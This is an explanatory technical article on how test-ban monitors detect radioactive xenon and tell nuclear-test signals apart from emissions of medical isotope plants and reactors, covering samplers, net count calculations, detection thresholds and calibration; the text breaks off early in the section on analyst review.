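# Radioactive xenon from medical isotope plants and the sorting of detections in nuclear test monitoring

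## Why test-ban monitors look for radioactive xenon

Xenon is a noble gas that makes up less than one part in ten million of ordinary air. Almost all of it is stable, but splitting uranium or plutonium creates radioactive forms that barely occur in nature, and a nuclear explosion makes a great deal of them at once. Because xenon reacts with almost nothing, some of it can reach the open air even from an explosion deep underground. An international network of stations therefore samples the air day and night for radioactive xenon, or radioxenon, as one sign of a banned nuclear test.

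Nuclear explosions release radioactive xenon, but so do reactors and plants that make medical isotopes from uranium. These lawful sources account for nearly all the radioactive xenon that monitoring stations detect, so most of the analysts' work is deciding which detections deserve attention. People who test AI models face a similar problem when a test result fits both a permitted use and a prohibited one.

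### The treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in New York on 24 September 1996, after states had carried out some 2,000 nuclear tests. It prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, military or otherwise, in every environment, according to the *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) of the CTBTO, the treaty's organization in Vienna. Banning even very small tests makes monitoring harder because they leave much fainter traces than large ones.

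Thirty years on, the treaty is still not in force. It takes effect 180 days after ratification by all 44 named states, which took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors around that time. Nine of these ratifications are missing. Eight states, including the United States and China, never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). Support elsewhere is nearly universal. After Tonga ratified in July 2026, the treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026).

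States that have signed the treaty already have a legal duty not to defeat its purpose, so they are not free to test even though it is not yet in force. But until it is, members cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event, which would be the strongest way to check for a test. They have to rely on what instruments detect from a distance.

### The network and its data centre

Those instruments form the International Monitoring System (IMS). When complete, it will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* divides the stations into 170 seismic stations that measure shock waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations that measure sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations that measure very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere, and 80 radionuclide stations that measure radioactivity in the air. (A radionuclide is a radioactive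 atom.) The system detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017.

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations record waves, which travel fast and let analysts work out where and when something happened, and often whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. Waves do not reliably show whether an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough charge of ordinary explosive also shakes the ground. Radioactive debris can show this because it contains fission products, the fragments of split atoms, which only a nuclear reaction produces. The CTBTO guide *Radionuclide monitoring* therefore describes radionuclide measurement as the only IMS technology that can confirm an explosion was nuclear.

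This gap is central to a current dispute. Early in 2026 the US government alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for the treaty, argues in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the seismic data are inconclusive. He adds that the IMS may be unable to tell such a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. Fission products traceable to the site would have done much to settle the dispute.

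All stations send their data to the International Data Centre (IDC), the CTBTO division in Vienna that processes them. Software analyses each measurement, then human analysts check and correct the result. The IDC sends both the raw data and its reports to the signatory states. According to the CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*, the IDC leaves the final judgement on whether anyone has tested a weapon to the states, and many of them run a national data centre for this purpose.

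In 2024, for example, the Belgian centre picked out ten xenon samples from the whole network because an isotope was abnormally high or the mixture of isotopes was abnormal (Gueibe, De Meutter and colleagues, 2025, *Technical and scientific activities of the Belgian Data Centre*). The team concluded that all ten most likely came from civilian sources. As is typical in the field, they reported that the evidence gave no clear indication of an explosion, which is a weaker finding than proof that there was none.

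### How xenon gets out of the ground

Roughly a tenth of a nuclear explosion's energy is released later as residual radiation, mostly from the decay of fission products. After an explosion in the open air, the solid products cling to dust that the wind carries for thousands of kilometres, and filters at the radionuclide stations catch these particles. After a test in a deep, well-sealed shaft, most fission products stay in the molten and broken rock around the blast because they are reactive elements or solids at ordinary temperatures.

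Xenon forms no compounds under the conditions of an underground nuclear test and doesn't attach to dust, so it remains a gas and can rise through cracks and pores. Records of releases from American underground tests show that xenon isotopes were the most likely of all the products to escape. The amount that escapes varies enormously with the depth, the rock and the quality of the seal. A well-contained test may leak too little for any distant station to detect, so finding no xenon is weak evidence that no test took place.

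When enough xenon escapes, distant stations can detect it. After North Korea's first test, in October 2006, a station more than 7,000 km away at Yellowknife in northern Canada measured xenon at about the time and in about the amount that weather models predicted for a leak from the test site.

### The four isotopes

Isotopes of an element differ in the number of neutrons in their nuclei. Four radioactive isotopes of xenon matter for test monitoring: Xe-131m, Xe-133m, Xe-133 and Xe-135. The number is the total of protons and neutrons in the nucleus. The m stands for "metastable" and means that the nucleus holds extra energy for a while before releasing it.

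Fission produces only part of this xenon directly; the rest forms as other fission fragments decay. The fragments of a split uranium nucleus have too many neutrons, and they reduce the excess by beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron. Each decay moves the atom one place up the periodic table without changing its total number of protons and neutrons, so iodine becomes xenon with the same mass number. Iodine-135, which has a half-life of under seven hours, decays to Xe-135. Iodine-133 has a half-life of a little under a day and decays mostly to Xe-133, with about 3% of decays producing Xe-133m instead. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, and only about 1% of its decays produce Xe-131m; the rest produce stable xenon.

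Radioxenon keeps forming after the explosion as radioactive iodine decays. Iodine is reactive and tends to stay in the rock, so gas that escapes in the first minutes has a different mix of xenon isotopes from gas that escapes days later, after more of the iodine has decayed. Analysts use these differences when they compare isotope ratios.

Once the xenon has separated from its parent iodine, each xenon isotope decays at its own rate. An isotope's half-life, *T*, is the time in which half of its atoms decay, so the fraction left after time *t* is (1/2)^(*t*/*T*).

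| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 1 day | Left after 7 days | Left after 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xe-135 | 9.1 hours | 16% | 3 parts in a million | practically none |
| Xe-133m | 2.2 days | 73% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Xe-133 | 5.2 days | 88% | 39% | 6% |
| Xe-131m | 11.8 days | 94% | 66% | 29% |

These half-lives are long enough for at least some of the gas to cross a continent or an ocean, and short enough that old releases do not build up in the atmosphere from year to year. Xe-135 is good evidence of a recent release because it decays fastest, but for the same reason distant stations seldom detect it. Very often, Xe-133 is the only radioactive xenon isotope measurable in a sample.

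### Counting decays

A sample's activity is its rate of radioactive decay, measured in becquerels (Bq). One becquerel is one decay per second. For air, monitors use the activity concentration, which is the activity in each cubic metre. Xenon's is so low that they measure it in millibecquerels (thousandths of a becquerel) per cubic metre, or mBq/m³. At 1 mBq/m³, the xenon in a cubic metre of air produces one decay about every 17 minutes.

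Xenon systems at IMS stations can detect Xe-133 at around 0.2 mBq/m³. With a half-life of 5.2 days, that corresponds to about 130 atoms of Xe-133 in a cubic metre of air. To detect so few atoms, a station must first collect the xenon from many cubic metres of air and concentrate it. This sensitivity gives a handful of stations a chance of noticing a leak on the other side of the world, but it also means that they pick up xenon from lawful sources, which makes tests harder to identify.

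### How xenon lost its status as near-proof

Before xenon monitoring began, many of its planners expected any radioxenon in the air to be "smoking gun" evidence of a nuclear test. This was reasonable given what they knew. The isotopes hardly occur in nature and decay within weeks, and many assumed that releases from nuclear facilities would matter only nearby. Few had measured how much radioxenon was in the air.

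Within a few years, field trials of the new automatic samplers showed that they also pick up xenon from civilian sources. In the north-eastern United States, one of the first systems detected Xe-133 and Xe-135 that probably came from several power reactors in the region. The developers then ran their competing designs side by side in south-western Germany, where the IMS now has a station on Schauinsland mountain. Reactors surround the site, which also lies downwind of a medical isotope plant, and 40 to 66 per cent of measurements there contain civilian xenon.

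A system that began work in Ottawa in June 2001 soon recorded Xe-133 at many times the German levels, and it frequently found all four isotopes together. By the old expectation, such samples were about as suspicious as any could be. The xenon came from Chalk River Laboratories, a Canadian site that made medical isotopes and was then the largest single source of radioxenon in the world. A similar system in Tahiti found almost no radioxenon. A reading that was routine in Ottawa would therefore have been remarkable in Tahiti, and no single worldwide threshold could separate routine readings from remarkable ones.

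The Protocol, the technical part of the treaty, lists the background of natural and man-made radionuclides among the factors the IDC may consider when it screens events. But in 1996 nobody had a good idea of how large the xenon background was or how far it reached.

Four kinds of lawful source produce it:

- Medical isotope plants are the largest. They irradiate uranium briefly in a reactor and then dissolve it to extract molybdenum-99, from which hospitals obtain the tracer technetium-99m. Dissolving the uranium frees the xenon, and a plant with high emissions can release as much Xe-133 in a day as a small underground test might leak.
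- Power reactors create far more xenon than the isotope plants, but sealed fuel rods retain nearly all of it. Their releases are small and widespread. A reactor starting up can also send out Xe-135 with no other xenon isotope at a detectable level.
- Research reactors release xenon in the same way. Some of them also irradiate the uranium for isotope plants.
- Hospitals use Xe-133 itself for lung scans and iodine-131 for thyroid treatment, and the iodine decays partly into Xe-131m.

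Accidents such as those at Chernobyl and Fukushima released far more xenon than any of these, but it was gone within months. Isotope plants release fresh xenon every week.

### Two ways to be wrong

With this background, a monitor can flag an innocent release as suspect (a false positive) or pass a real test as innocent (a false negative). In 2014, a year without a declared nuclear test, about 32 per cent of 10,662 samples from 23 IMS stations, or some 3,450, contained Xe-133 above the level at which analysts count it as detected. If states had treated each one as a sign of a test, they would have faced more than nine false alarms a day. Dismissing them all would have avoided the false alarms but left no chance of catching a leak from a real test.

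False positives take up the time of a small number of analysts, and a state that publicized one would be accusing another of a serious violation because of xenon from a medical isotope plant. A false negative lets a violation go unnoticed, and some governments would consider even a small chance of that unacceptable. Changing the alarm threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires more information, such as the sample's isotope ratios, the path of the wind, or emissions from known plants on the days in question.

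### The network in 2026

The radionuclide part of the IMS is nearly complete, except for its xenon systems. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 73 of the 80 radionuclide stations were certified at the end of 2025, meaning that they met the technical requirements and worked as regular parts of the network. All 80 are meant to sample particles, but only 40 are meant to measure xenon at first. The CTBTO had installed 32 of those 40 xenon systems and certified 26. If the treaty enters into force, its members will decide whether to equip the other 40 stations.

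These figures probably still hold for the stations themselves, because the CTBTO had certified 307 facilities across all technologies by the end of 2025 and gave the same total in July 2026. It counts xenon systems separately, so a few more of those may have been certified since. Certified systems are not always in service. In 2024 the xenon systems delivered 87 per cent of the data they should have, compared with 96 per cent for the particle samplers.

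The CTBTO installed five new-generation xenon systems during 2025. The new designs take a sample every six or eight hours, compared with 12 or 24 for older ones, and can detect smaller amounts of xenon. They are more likely to catch a faint leak from a test, but they will also detect more xenon from isotope plants and reactors, so analysts will have more samples to explain.

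## From an air sample to a measured activity

A xenon system at an IMS station works without an operator. It draws in air, separates the xenon, counts the radioactive decays in it and sends the result to Vienna. For one real sample, xecon's *Xenon Sample Analysis* records when each step began and ended. (Xecon is an analysis program from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI.)

The sampler, a Swedish SAUNA, collected air from 10:13 to 22:00 on 25 March 2007. Over the next seven hours and 24 minutes, it purified the xenon and moved it into the detector, then counted decays for just over 11 hours. The count ended about 30 hours after sampling began. Moring (2021), in *The CTBT IMS radionuclide network*, puts the usual delay at 30 or 48 hours, depending on the type of system.

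The system isolates xenon by drying the air and passing it over an adsorbent, a porous material that holds xenon longer than it holds nitrogen or oxygen, then heating the material to release the xenon. It must also remove radon, a natural radioactive gas whose decay products emit radiation at energies that overlap with xenon's. *Radioxenon net count calculations revisited* (Cooper, Auer and colleagues, 2019) reports that current systems can cut the radon more than 100,000-fold. The analysis still has to correct for the few radon atoms that get through.

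In the 2007 sample, 1.15 cm³ of xenon reached the detector, almost all of it stable. Every cubic metre of air contains 0.087 cm³ of xenon, so analysts can calculate that the sample represents 13.2 m³ of air. The sampler had drawn in 18.55 m³, so it seems to have lost nearly 30 per cent of the xenon before the measurement. Ely, Cooper and colleagues (2013) point out in *Advanced Spectral Analysis for Radioxenon Project* that too little xenon makes the result uncertain, while too much suggests that another gas, such as carbon dioxide, has contaminated the sample.

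The xenon decayed during the nearly 19 hours between the middle of the collection and the middle of the count, leaving about 90 per cent of any Xe-133 but only 24 per cent of any Xe-135. The analysis corrects for this loss, but with fewer decays to count, the result is still less certain.

### Older and newer samplers

SAUNA and the French SPALAX are the two main older designs. SAUNA II, the version at many IMS stations, collects air for 12 hours and detects electrons and photons together. The original SPALAX collects air for 24 hours and detects only photons, but measures their energies much more precisely.

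By 2017 the CTBTO was evaluating SAUNA III, SPALAX NG, the American Xenon International and the Russian MIKS as successors. Each had to run for at least a year to show that it met the network's requirements, according to *Next Generation Noble Gas Systems for the IMS Network* by Plenteda, Gohla and colleagues. The table compares SAUNA II with three of these systems. Its figures come from the makers, in Berglund's *Next generation of SAUNA systems* for SAUNA II, Karlsson's *Lessons learned SAUNA III* for SAUNA III, Cegelec Defense's *SPALAX NG* (2023) and Teledyne Brown Engineering's *Xenon International*. The last four columns give detection limits in mBq/m³.

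| System | Collection | Xenon per sample | Xe-133 | Xe-131m | Xe-133m | Xe-135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAUNA II | 12 h | 1.2 cm³ | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| SAUNA III | 6 h | 3 cm³ | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| SPALAX NG | 8 h (or 4 or 12) | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Xenon International | 6 h | 2.5 cm³ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

A SAUNA III puts about 12 cm³ of xenon a day through its detectors, five times as much as a SAUNA II. It samples 40 m³ of air every six hours (Aldener, Axelsson and colleagues, 2023, *SAUNA III*). Shorter sampling also dilutes a brief plume less. If xenon passes a station for six hours, a 24-hour sample mixes it with 18 hours of clean air and gives a quarter of the plume's concentration.

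Small differences in the table mean little. Cegelec Defense and Teledyne Brown Engineering both use the word "threshold" for their limits, so they may mean a decision threshold, which is less than half of a detection limit. Karlsson's limits for SAUNA III are also slightly higher than those Berglund gave before field testing, which included 0.15 for Xe-133.

Trials at working stations give better evidence. Ringbom, Aldener and colleagues ran a prototype SAUNA III beside the existing SAUNA II in Stockholm from December 2016 and found very good agreement (*An intercomparison experiment between a SAUNA III and a SAUNA II*). Brander, Baur and colleagues (2022) tested Xenon International on Schauinsland for six months and found radioxenon in 473 of 719 samples, often several isotopes at once. The equipment has had more problems in routine service. The IMS had five SAUNA III systems by 2025, and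 Karlsson lists worn pumps, corroded drains and software that crashed and lost data when the internet connection failed.

### Counting electrons and photons together

In SAUNA and Xenon International, the xenon sits in a hollow plastic cell that gives off a flash of light when an electron hits it. A sodium iodide crystal around the cell detects gamma rays and X-rays. The electronics select coincidences, in which both detectors respond at the same moment. Stray radiation seldom triggers both, so counting only coincidences removes most of the background.

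The isotopes emit electrons and photons of different energies, measured in kiloelectronvolts (keV). Xe-133 and Xe-135 emit beta electrons with a wide range of energies. In most decays of Xe-131m and Xe-133m, the extra energy of the nucleus ejects one of the atom's inner electrons, called a conversion electron. For each isotope, these electrons all have nearly the same energy. Another electron then drops into the gap, and the atom usually emits an X-ray of about 30 keV.

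| Isotope | Main photon | Share of decays | Electron that comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xe-135 | 250 keV gamma ray | 90% | beta, wide range |
| Xe-133 | 81 keV gamma ray | 37% | beta, wide range |
| Xe-133 | X-ray near 31 keV | 48% | beta plus conversion electron |
| Xe-131m | X-ray near 30 keV | 54% | conversion electron, 129 keV |
| Xe-133m | X-ray near 30 keV | 56% | conversion electron, about 200 keV |

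Plotting electron energy against photon energy gives a two-dimensional spectrum in which each isotope has its own area. The analysis marks these areas with rectangles called regions of interest. In Xenon International, for example, the region for Xe-131m covers photons of 15–48 keV detected together with electrons of 90–164 keV. The region for Xe-133m covers the same photon range but electrons of 165–238 keV.

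For each measurement the station sends three spectra, according to Ringbom, who wrote the first version of the xecon software. The first is of the sample. The second, the gas background, is a count of the emptied cell shortly before the sample goes in. The third, the detector background, is a long count from an earlier date, which lasted seven days for the 2007 sample. Transmission adds little to the delay. Ansaranta, Ala-Heikkilä and Aarnio (2001) found in *Comparison of radionuclide data analysis results* that even in 2000 and 2001, when the network was still small, 94 per cent of the IDC's automatic results for particle filters reached Finland within ten minutes of the end of the count.

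The IDC's software then makes what specialists call the net count calculation:

1. It checks the energy scale against a short measurement of a known source, such as caesium-137, which the station takes before every sample. If the scale has drifted, counts fall into the wrong regions.
2. It adds up all the counts in each region, which gives the gross count.
3. It subtracts the detector background, scaled to the length of the count.
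4. It subtracts interference, the counts that one isotope produces in another's region. It works from high energies to low, starting with radon and ending with Xe-131m and Xe-133m.
5. It subtracts the counts from xenon that the previous sample left in the cell.
6. It compares the remaining net count with the decision threshold and converts it into an activity concentration.

The interference correction uses ratios measured during calibration. Suppose pure Xe-133 gave 10 counts in the Xe-131m region for every 100 in its own 81 keV region. For a sample with 200 net counts at 81 keV, the correction would subtract 20 counts from the Xe-131m region.

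To turn a net count *N* into a concentration *C*, the software uses

*C* = [*N* / (*ε*γ *ε*β *b*γ *b*β *V*)] × [*λT*c / (1 − e^(−*λT*c))] × e^(*λT*p) × [*λ* / (1 − e^(−*λT*a))]

The first bracket corrects for decays that the detectors miss and divides by the volume of air, *V*. The *ε* terms are the detection efficiencies for photons and electrons, and the *b* terms are the shares of decays that emit them. The other factors correct for decay during collection (*T*c), processing (*T*p) and counting (*T*a). The isotope's decay constant, *λ*, is ln 2 divided by its half-life. If the detectors in the 2007 example detected a typical 55 per cent of the photons and 92 per cent of the electrons, 1 mBq/m³ of Xe-133 would have given about 90 counts at 81 keV in 11 hours.

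The formula assumes that the concentration stayed constant during collection, which is rarely true when a plume passes. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reporting the activity in the detector at the start of the count and leaving assumptions about the plume to the analysts who model the weather.

Cooper and colleagues also compare two ways of drawing the regions. Xenon International uses seven, while SAUNA II uses ten and combines them differently depending on whether the software has found Xe-131m or Xe-133m. SAUNA II's method can give more precise results, but they object that failing to detect an isotope does not prove its absence. A series of such yes-or-no decisions can bias the result and make it look more certain than it is.

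### Fitting a high-resolution spectrum

The original SPALAX has no electron detector. Its germanium crystal resolves photon energies finely enough for the four isotopes' gamma rays to form distinct peaks at 81, 164, 233 and 250 keV. But only 2 per cent of Xe-131m decays and 10 per cent of Xe-133m decays emit a gamma ray. More than half of the decays of either isotope emit an X-ray near 30 keV, where the X-rays of all four isotopes overlap.

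The IDC therefore fits the gamma rays and X-rays together by least squares. Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues write this method as *A·X* = *B* in *Is there a potential for further enhancing IDC spectrum analysis methods*. *B* contains the measured counts around the four gamma peaks and in the X-ray region, and *X* contains the unknown amounts of the four xenon isotopes. The matrix *A*, which comes from calibration and nuclear data, gives the counts each isotope should produce at each energy. There are more equations than unknowns, and because of random variation no *X* satisfies them all. The software picks the *X* that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between *A·X* and *B*.

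Xe-133 and Xe-135 decay into caesium, whose X-rays have about 1 keV more energy than xenon's, so the fit can partly separate the two sets of X-rays. Xe-131m and Xe-133m emit identical X-rays, so the fit can distinguish them only by their weak gamma peaks. This occasionally creates a false detection. If the spectrum has a chance bump near 233 keV, the fit attributes it to Xe-133m. Real Xe-133m would emit more than five X-rays for every gamma ray at that energy. Because these X-rays are missing from the spectrum, the fit cancels them with a negative amount of Xe-131m, which is physically impossible. In such cases an ordinary peak search finds neither isotope.

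Since 2017, IDC analysts have been able to check the fit with alternative calculations. They can use the gamma peaks alone, or assign all the X-rays to one isotope to get an upper limit for it. If one of the two isotopes has a visible gamma peak, they can calculate its share of the X-rays and assign the rest to the other. Ely and colleagues, who wrote software for the US national data centre, left the X-rays out. In the few cases they examined, the uncertainty of the X-ray fit tended to outweigh the information it added.

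SPALAX NG avoids much of this problem by adding silicon electron detectors. These measure the energy of the 129 keV electron from Xe-131m with a resolution of about 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in plastic, so the regions for Xe-131m and Xe-133m no longer overlap. However, the silicon cell detects only about half of the electrons.

### Particle filters

The particle stations collect dust on a filter for 24 hours, let short-lived natural radioactivity decay for 24 hours and then count for another 24. The IDC searches their germanium spectra for 84 isotopes. Its software slides a window along the spectrum, 1.25 times as wide as a peak is at half its height. If *R* is that peak width in channels (the narrow energy steps of the spectrum) and *B* is the baseline count per channel, the window holds 1.25*RB* baseline counts. Their random spread is the square root of that number. Per channel,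 this gives a critical level of

*L* = *B* + *k*√(*B* / 1.25*R*)

where *k* sets the rate of false alarms. The software reports a peak where the average count per channel in the window, *S*, reaches *L*. It then estimates the peak's area *A* and uncertainty *u*:

*A* = 1.25*R*(*S* − *B*) / 0.85891

*u* = √(1.25*R*(*S* + *B*)) / 0.85891

The constant is needed because a window of this width contains 85.891 per cent of a bell-shaped peak. With a peak width of 4 channels, a baseline of 20 counts and *k* = 1.645, the critical level is 23.3. An average of 30 counts is above this level, so it would qualify as a peak, with an area of 58 ± 18 counts.

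### When a count becomes a detection

Radioactive decay is random, so the detector background varies from one count to the next, and a sample without xenon can have a positive net count by chance. Analysts need to know how large a net count must be to qualify as a detection, and how much xenon a sample must contain for them to be fairly sure of detecting it. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* traces the standard answers to a 1968 paper by the chemist Lloyd Currie.

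Suppose the background gives *B* counts on average, and the station counts the background and the sample for equally long. Random counts of this kind follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the sample contains no xenon, the net count is the difference between two such counts, so its variance is 2*B* and its standard deviation √(2*B*). Chance alone exceeds 1.645 standard deviations in 5 per cent of cases. The decision threshold is therefore

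*L*C = 1.645√(2*B*) = 2.33√*B*

The detection limit is the true net count that would exceed this threshold 95 per cent of the time. The xenon's own decays also vary at random, which raises the variance to *L*D + 2*B*. Solving *L*D = *L*C + 1.645√(*L*D + 2*B*) gives

*L*D = 2.71 + 4.65√*B*

With 10 background counts, the threshold is 2.33√10 = 7.4 net counts, and the detection limit is 2.71 + 4.65√10 = 17.4 net counts. A sample therefore needs at least 18 gross counts, or 8 net counts, to qualify as a detection. At 90 counts per mBq/m³, the detection limit corresponds to a minimum detectable concentration (MDC) of about 0.19 mBq/m³, close to the makers' figures for Xe-133.

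The decision threshold is used to judge a result after the measurement, whereas the MDC is the concentration the system can reliably detect, assessed before a sample is taken. Requiring results to exceed the MDC would cut false detections from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent but miss half of the samples whose true concentration equals the MDC. For this reason ISO 11929, the international standard for such measurements, rules out the practice. The US review software marks results above the MDC in red and those between the two limits in yellow. The IDC puts samples in which no isotope exceeds its decision threshold into Level A, the lowest of its three levels.

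Even a perfect calculation produces many false detections when the false-positive rate is 5 per cent. A SAUNA II tests two samples a day for four isotopes, so in air without any radioxenon it would report a false detection about every two and a half days. A SAUNA III, which tests four samples a day, would report one about every 30 hours.

The formulas also become unreliable at very low counts, which are normal for Xe-131m and Xe-133m. In 259 gas background spectra from one SAUNA III, counts averaged 2.2 in one region and 2.8 in the other. If the background were zero, Currie's threshold would also be zero, and a single stray count would pass as a detection. SPALAX NG therefore uses a minimum threshold of 3.3 counts whenever the background is below 2.

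### False detections from the software

The IDC found more Xe-131m and Xe-133m than chance could explain. One cause is the plastic cell, which absorbs some xenon and releases it during the next measurement. This memory effect is typically 3 to 5 per cent in uncoated cells. If a strong sample gave 1,000 counts, the next measurement could include 30 to 50 counts from it, less whatever had decayed in between. The software estimates these leftover counts from the gas background and subtracts them. An aluminium oxide coating reduces the effect to less than 0.1 per cent.

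Subtracting the radon contribution can create false detections. Suppose the radon region usually has 70 background counts but by chance has only 50. The software then calculates −20 counts of radon. If each radon count normally comes with 0.3 counts in the Xe-133 region, the software subtracts −6, which adds six counts to the Xe-133 result. The negative number also enters the estimate of random variation and lowers the decision threshold, which makes a false detection even more likely.

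Liu, Muramoto and Kalinowski measured the effect in *Enhancements on the decision threshold algorithm of the net count calculation method*, using 967 pairs of spectra from a detector at Takasaki in Japan, recorded between 2014 and 2016. Each pair consisted of a sample and its gas background. They analysed the pairs first without memory subtraction, then with subtraction every time, and finally with subtraction only when the gas background contained a detectable amount of the isotope.

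Subtracting leftover xenon every time produced more detections of Xe-131m and Xe-133m than never subtracting it, even though removing it should make detections rarer. When Liu and colleagues replaced negative net counts with zero, the detection rates fell sharply. Nobody knows how much xenon each sample contained, but that hardly weakens the result. The spectra were the same each time, so the extra detections must have come from the calculation.

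The IDC had already changed its software in 2018. Until then, the program made yes-or-no decisions about applying interference corrections and always subtracted the memory effect. Kalinowski and colleagues describe how the new version dropped these decisions. Detections of Xe-131m and Xe-133m became less frequent, but negative corrections could still distort the threshold in samples with few counts. In 7 of 414 samples from a SAUNA III, the calculated variance was negative, so the threshold would have been the square root of a negative number.

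Kalinowski and colleagues consider yes-or-no decisions for both corrections the simplest fix, but Cooper and colleagues criticize such decisions as a source of bias. Replacing negative values with zero also keeps random errors in the corrections from canceling out, so over many samples the software subtracts slightly too much. That may be acceptable for deciding whether xenon is present, but it is a drawback for anyone who needs accurate averages or isotope ratios.

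FOI's newer method uses a matrix to solve for all the isotopes at once and adjusts the threshold for negative backgrounds. In simulations by Ringbom, it produced fewer false detections, especially of Xe-131m and Xe-133m. The IDC began introducing it for SAUNA III in 2021.

The International Data Centre (IDC) probably still reports some false detections. In *Global and automatic analysis of radioxenons in spectrum*, Mano, Paradis and colleagues reanalysed about a month of SAUNA III data from the winter of 2024–25 by fitting the whole spectrum instead of counting events in separate regions. For Xe-133, the new method found all 88 detections and the IDC found 86. For Xe-131m and Xe-133m, 18 per cent of the detections appeared only in the IDC's results, and the team suspects that most of these were false. The 18 per cent is only a rough guide because the data cover a short period and the team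 was testing its own method.

Radiation from outside the sample can also trigger an automatic alarm. On 15 March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, software in Finland raised an alarm over iodine and caesium on a particle filter from Takasaki. Moring, who was on duty, looked at the partial spectra that the station sends every two hours. They showed no man-made isotopes for the first 18 hours of the count, then clear peaks. Contamination on the filter would have appeared from the start, so the radiation had to come from the plume that had just reached the station, not from the air that had passed through the filter days earlier.

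### Calibration and test gas

All these calculations depend on knowing what fraction of decays the detectors catch. The usual way to find out is to measure a source of known strength, but radioxenon decays too quickly for that to be easy. Coincidence detectors offer a way round this. In the simplest case, where every decay emits one electron and one photon, *A* decays produce *N*β = *Aε*β electron counts, *N*γ = *Aε*γ photon counts and *N*βγ = *Aε*β*ε*γ coincidences. It follows that

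*A* = *N*β*N*γ / *N*βγ

If a detector counts 9,000 electrons, 5,000 photons and 4,500 coincidences between them, there were 10,000 decays, and the detector's efficiency is 90 per cent for electrons and 50 per cent for photons. The calculation is more complicated for real isotopes because they can decay in several ways. Pure samples are also hard to get, since Xe-133m always comes with some Xe-133.

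To check whole systems, the CTBTO injects a known mixture of radioxenon into a station's air inlet. The station measures it like any other sample, and the leftover gas goes to a laboratory for a second measurement. Wernsperger, Plenteda and colleagues report the 2019 results in *Implementation of a QA/QC programme for noble gas monitoring*. The Xe-133 measurements from an Australian station and the laboratory differed by 18 per cent, which was within the measurement uncertainty. The memory effect was about 0.1 per cent or less in nearly all the detectors they could assess, but 4.05 per cent in an uncoated cell in Stockholm.

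A Norwegian station did much worse, measuring 245 mBq/m³ of Xe-133 where the laboratory found 112. The team traced part of the discrepancy to a broken gas pipe in the system that stores samples after the count, a fault that routine analysis could not have revealed. The pipe did not explain why the station's ratio of Xe-131m to Xe-133 was 0.086 when the supplier's certificate gave 0.035, so the team also called for a check of the detector's calibration. An error that large would matter a great deal when analysts use isotope ratios to judge where xenon came from.

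The gas took nearly 13 days on average to reach the laboratory after shipment, by which time the Xe-135 had decayed. For that isotope, the station's measurement could be compared only with the supplier's certificate.

### A tracer test in Nevada

An experiment at the former US nuclear test site in Nevada tested the net count method on a known release. In October 2023, scientists set off chemical explosives in an underground cavity that also contained about 37 billion becquerels of Xe-127. This isotope has a half-life of 36 days and is not a fission product, so it could serve as a tracer for the xenon from a nuclear test. A SAUNA QB, a related Swedish system, collected 12-hour air samples 3.5 km from the tunnel entrance.

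In *Analysis of 127Xe tracer measurements using a net counts method*, Goodwin, Chester and colleagues had to define new regions of interest because Xe-127 emits a different mix of electrons and photons. They calculated the detection efficiencies with a computer model and checked them against laboratory samples of known strength. Of seven regions, they used four that did not overlap and matched the laboratory values.

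Two consecutive samples contained Xe-127 above the decision threshold:

| Collection period (UTC) | Measured (mBq/m³) | Decision threshold | MDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October, 04:38–16:38 | 3.08 ± 0.22 | 1.22 | 2.72 |
| 20–21 October, 16:38–04:38 | 1.75 ± 0.13 | 1.23 | 2.71 |

An analyst who accepted only results above the MDC would have missed the later sample, which was very probably a genuine detection. A weather model of a one-hour release at 15:00, after workers had switched on the tunnel's ventilation, also predicted xenon in both periods. No other sample between mid-September and late November exceeded the threshold.

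Goodwin and colleagues describe their threshold as a 68 per cent confidence limit, which would allow more false detections than the usual 5 per cent. But they compared the average result from four regions with the mean of the four separate thresholds. Averaging reduces the random variation in the result without lowering the threshold to match, so the test is stricter than the label suggests. This probably explains why well over a hundred other samples produced no false detection.

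They also warn that standard software would probably mistake Xe-127 for Xe-131m, Xe-133m or Xe-133, because Xe-127 counts fall into the same regions. But when they ran the standard analysis on these data, it reported none of the four usual isotopes. The Xe-127 concentration, a few mBq/m³, may have been too low to cause the error.

A separate analysis used Xcounts, a program from *A new algorithm for estimating radioxenon concentrations* that estimates all the isotopes and the background together instead of subtracting them in turn. It gave 2.83 and 1.42 mBq/m³, 8 and 19 per cent lower. Both analyses used the same computer model of the detector, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the match with the time of the release.

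## Analyst review and the sorting of samples into levels

The IDC's software assigns each sample a provisional level and issues an Automatic Radionuclide Report. An analyst then checks and corrects this report and issues a Reviewed Radionuclide Report. The levels run from 1 to 5 for particle filters and from A to C for xenon. A high level means that a sample is unusual for its station, but the sample may have nothing to do with a nuclear explosion.

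### What the analyst checks

The analyst first decides whether the measurement is good enough to use. A drifting energy scale or an implausible volume of xenon can make it unusable. If a xenon sample fails the minimum reliability criteria, the IDC assigns it no level, according to Nikkinen (2013) of the CTBTO. Otherwise, a faulty measurement could be mistaken for a sign of clean air.

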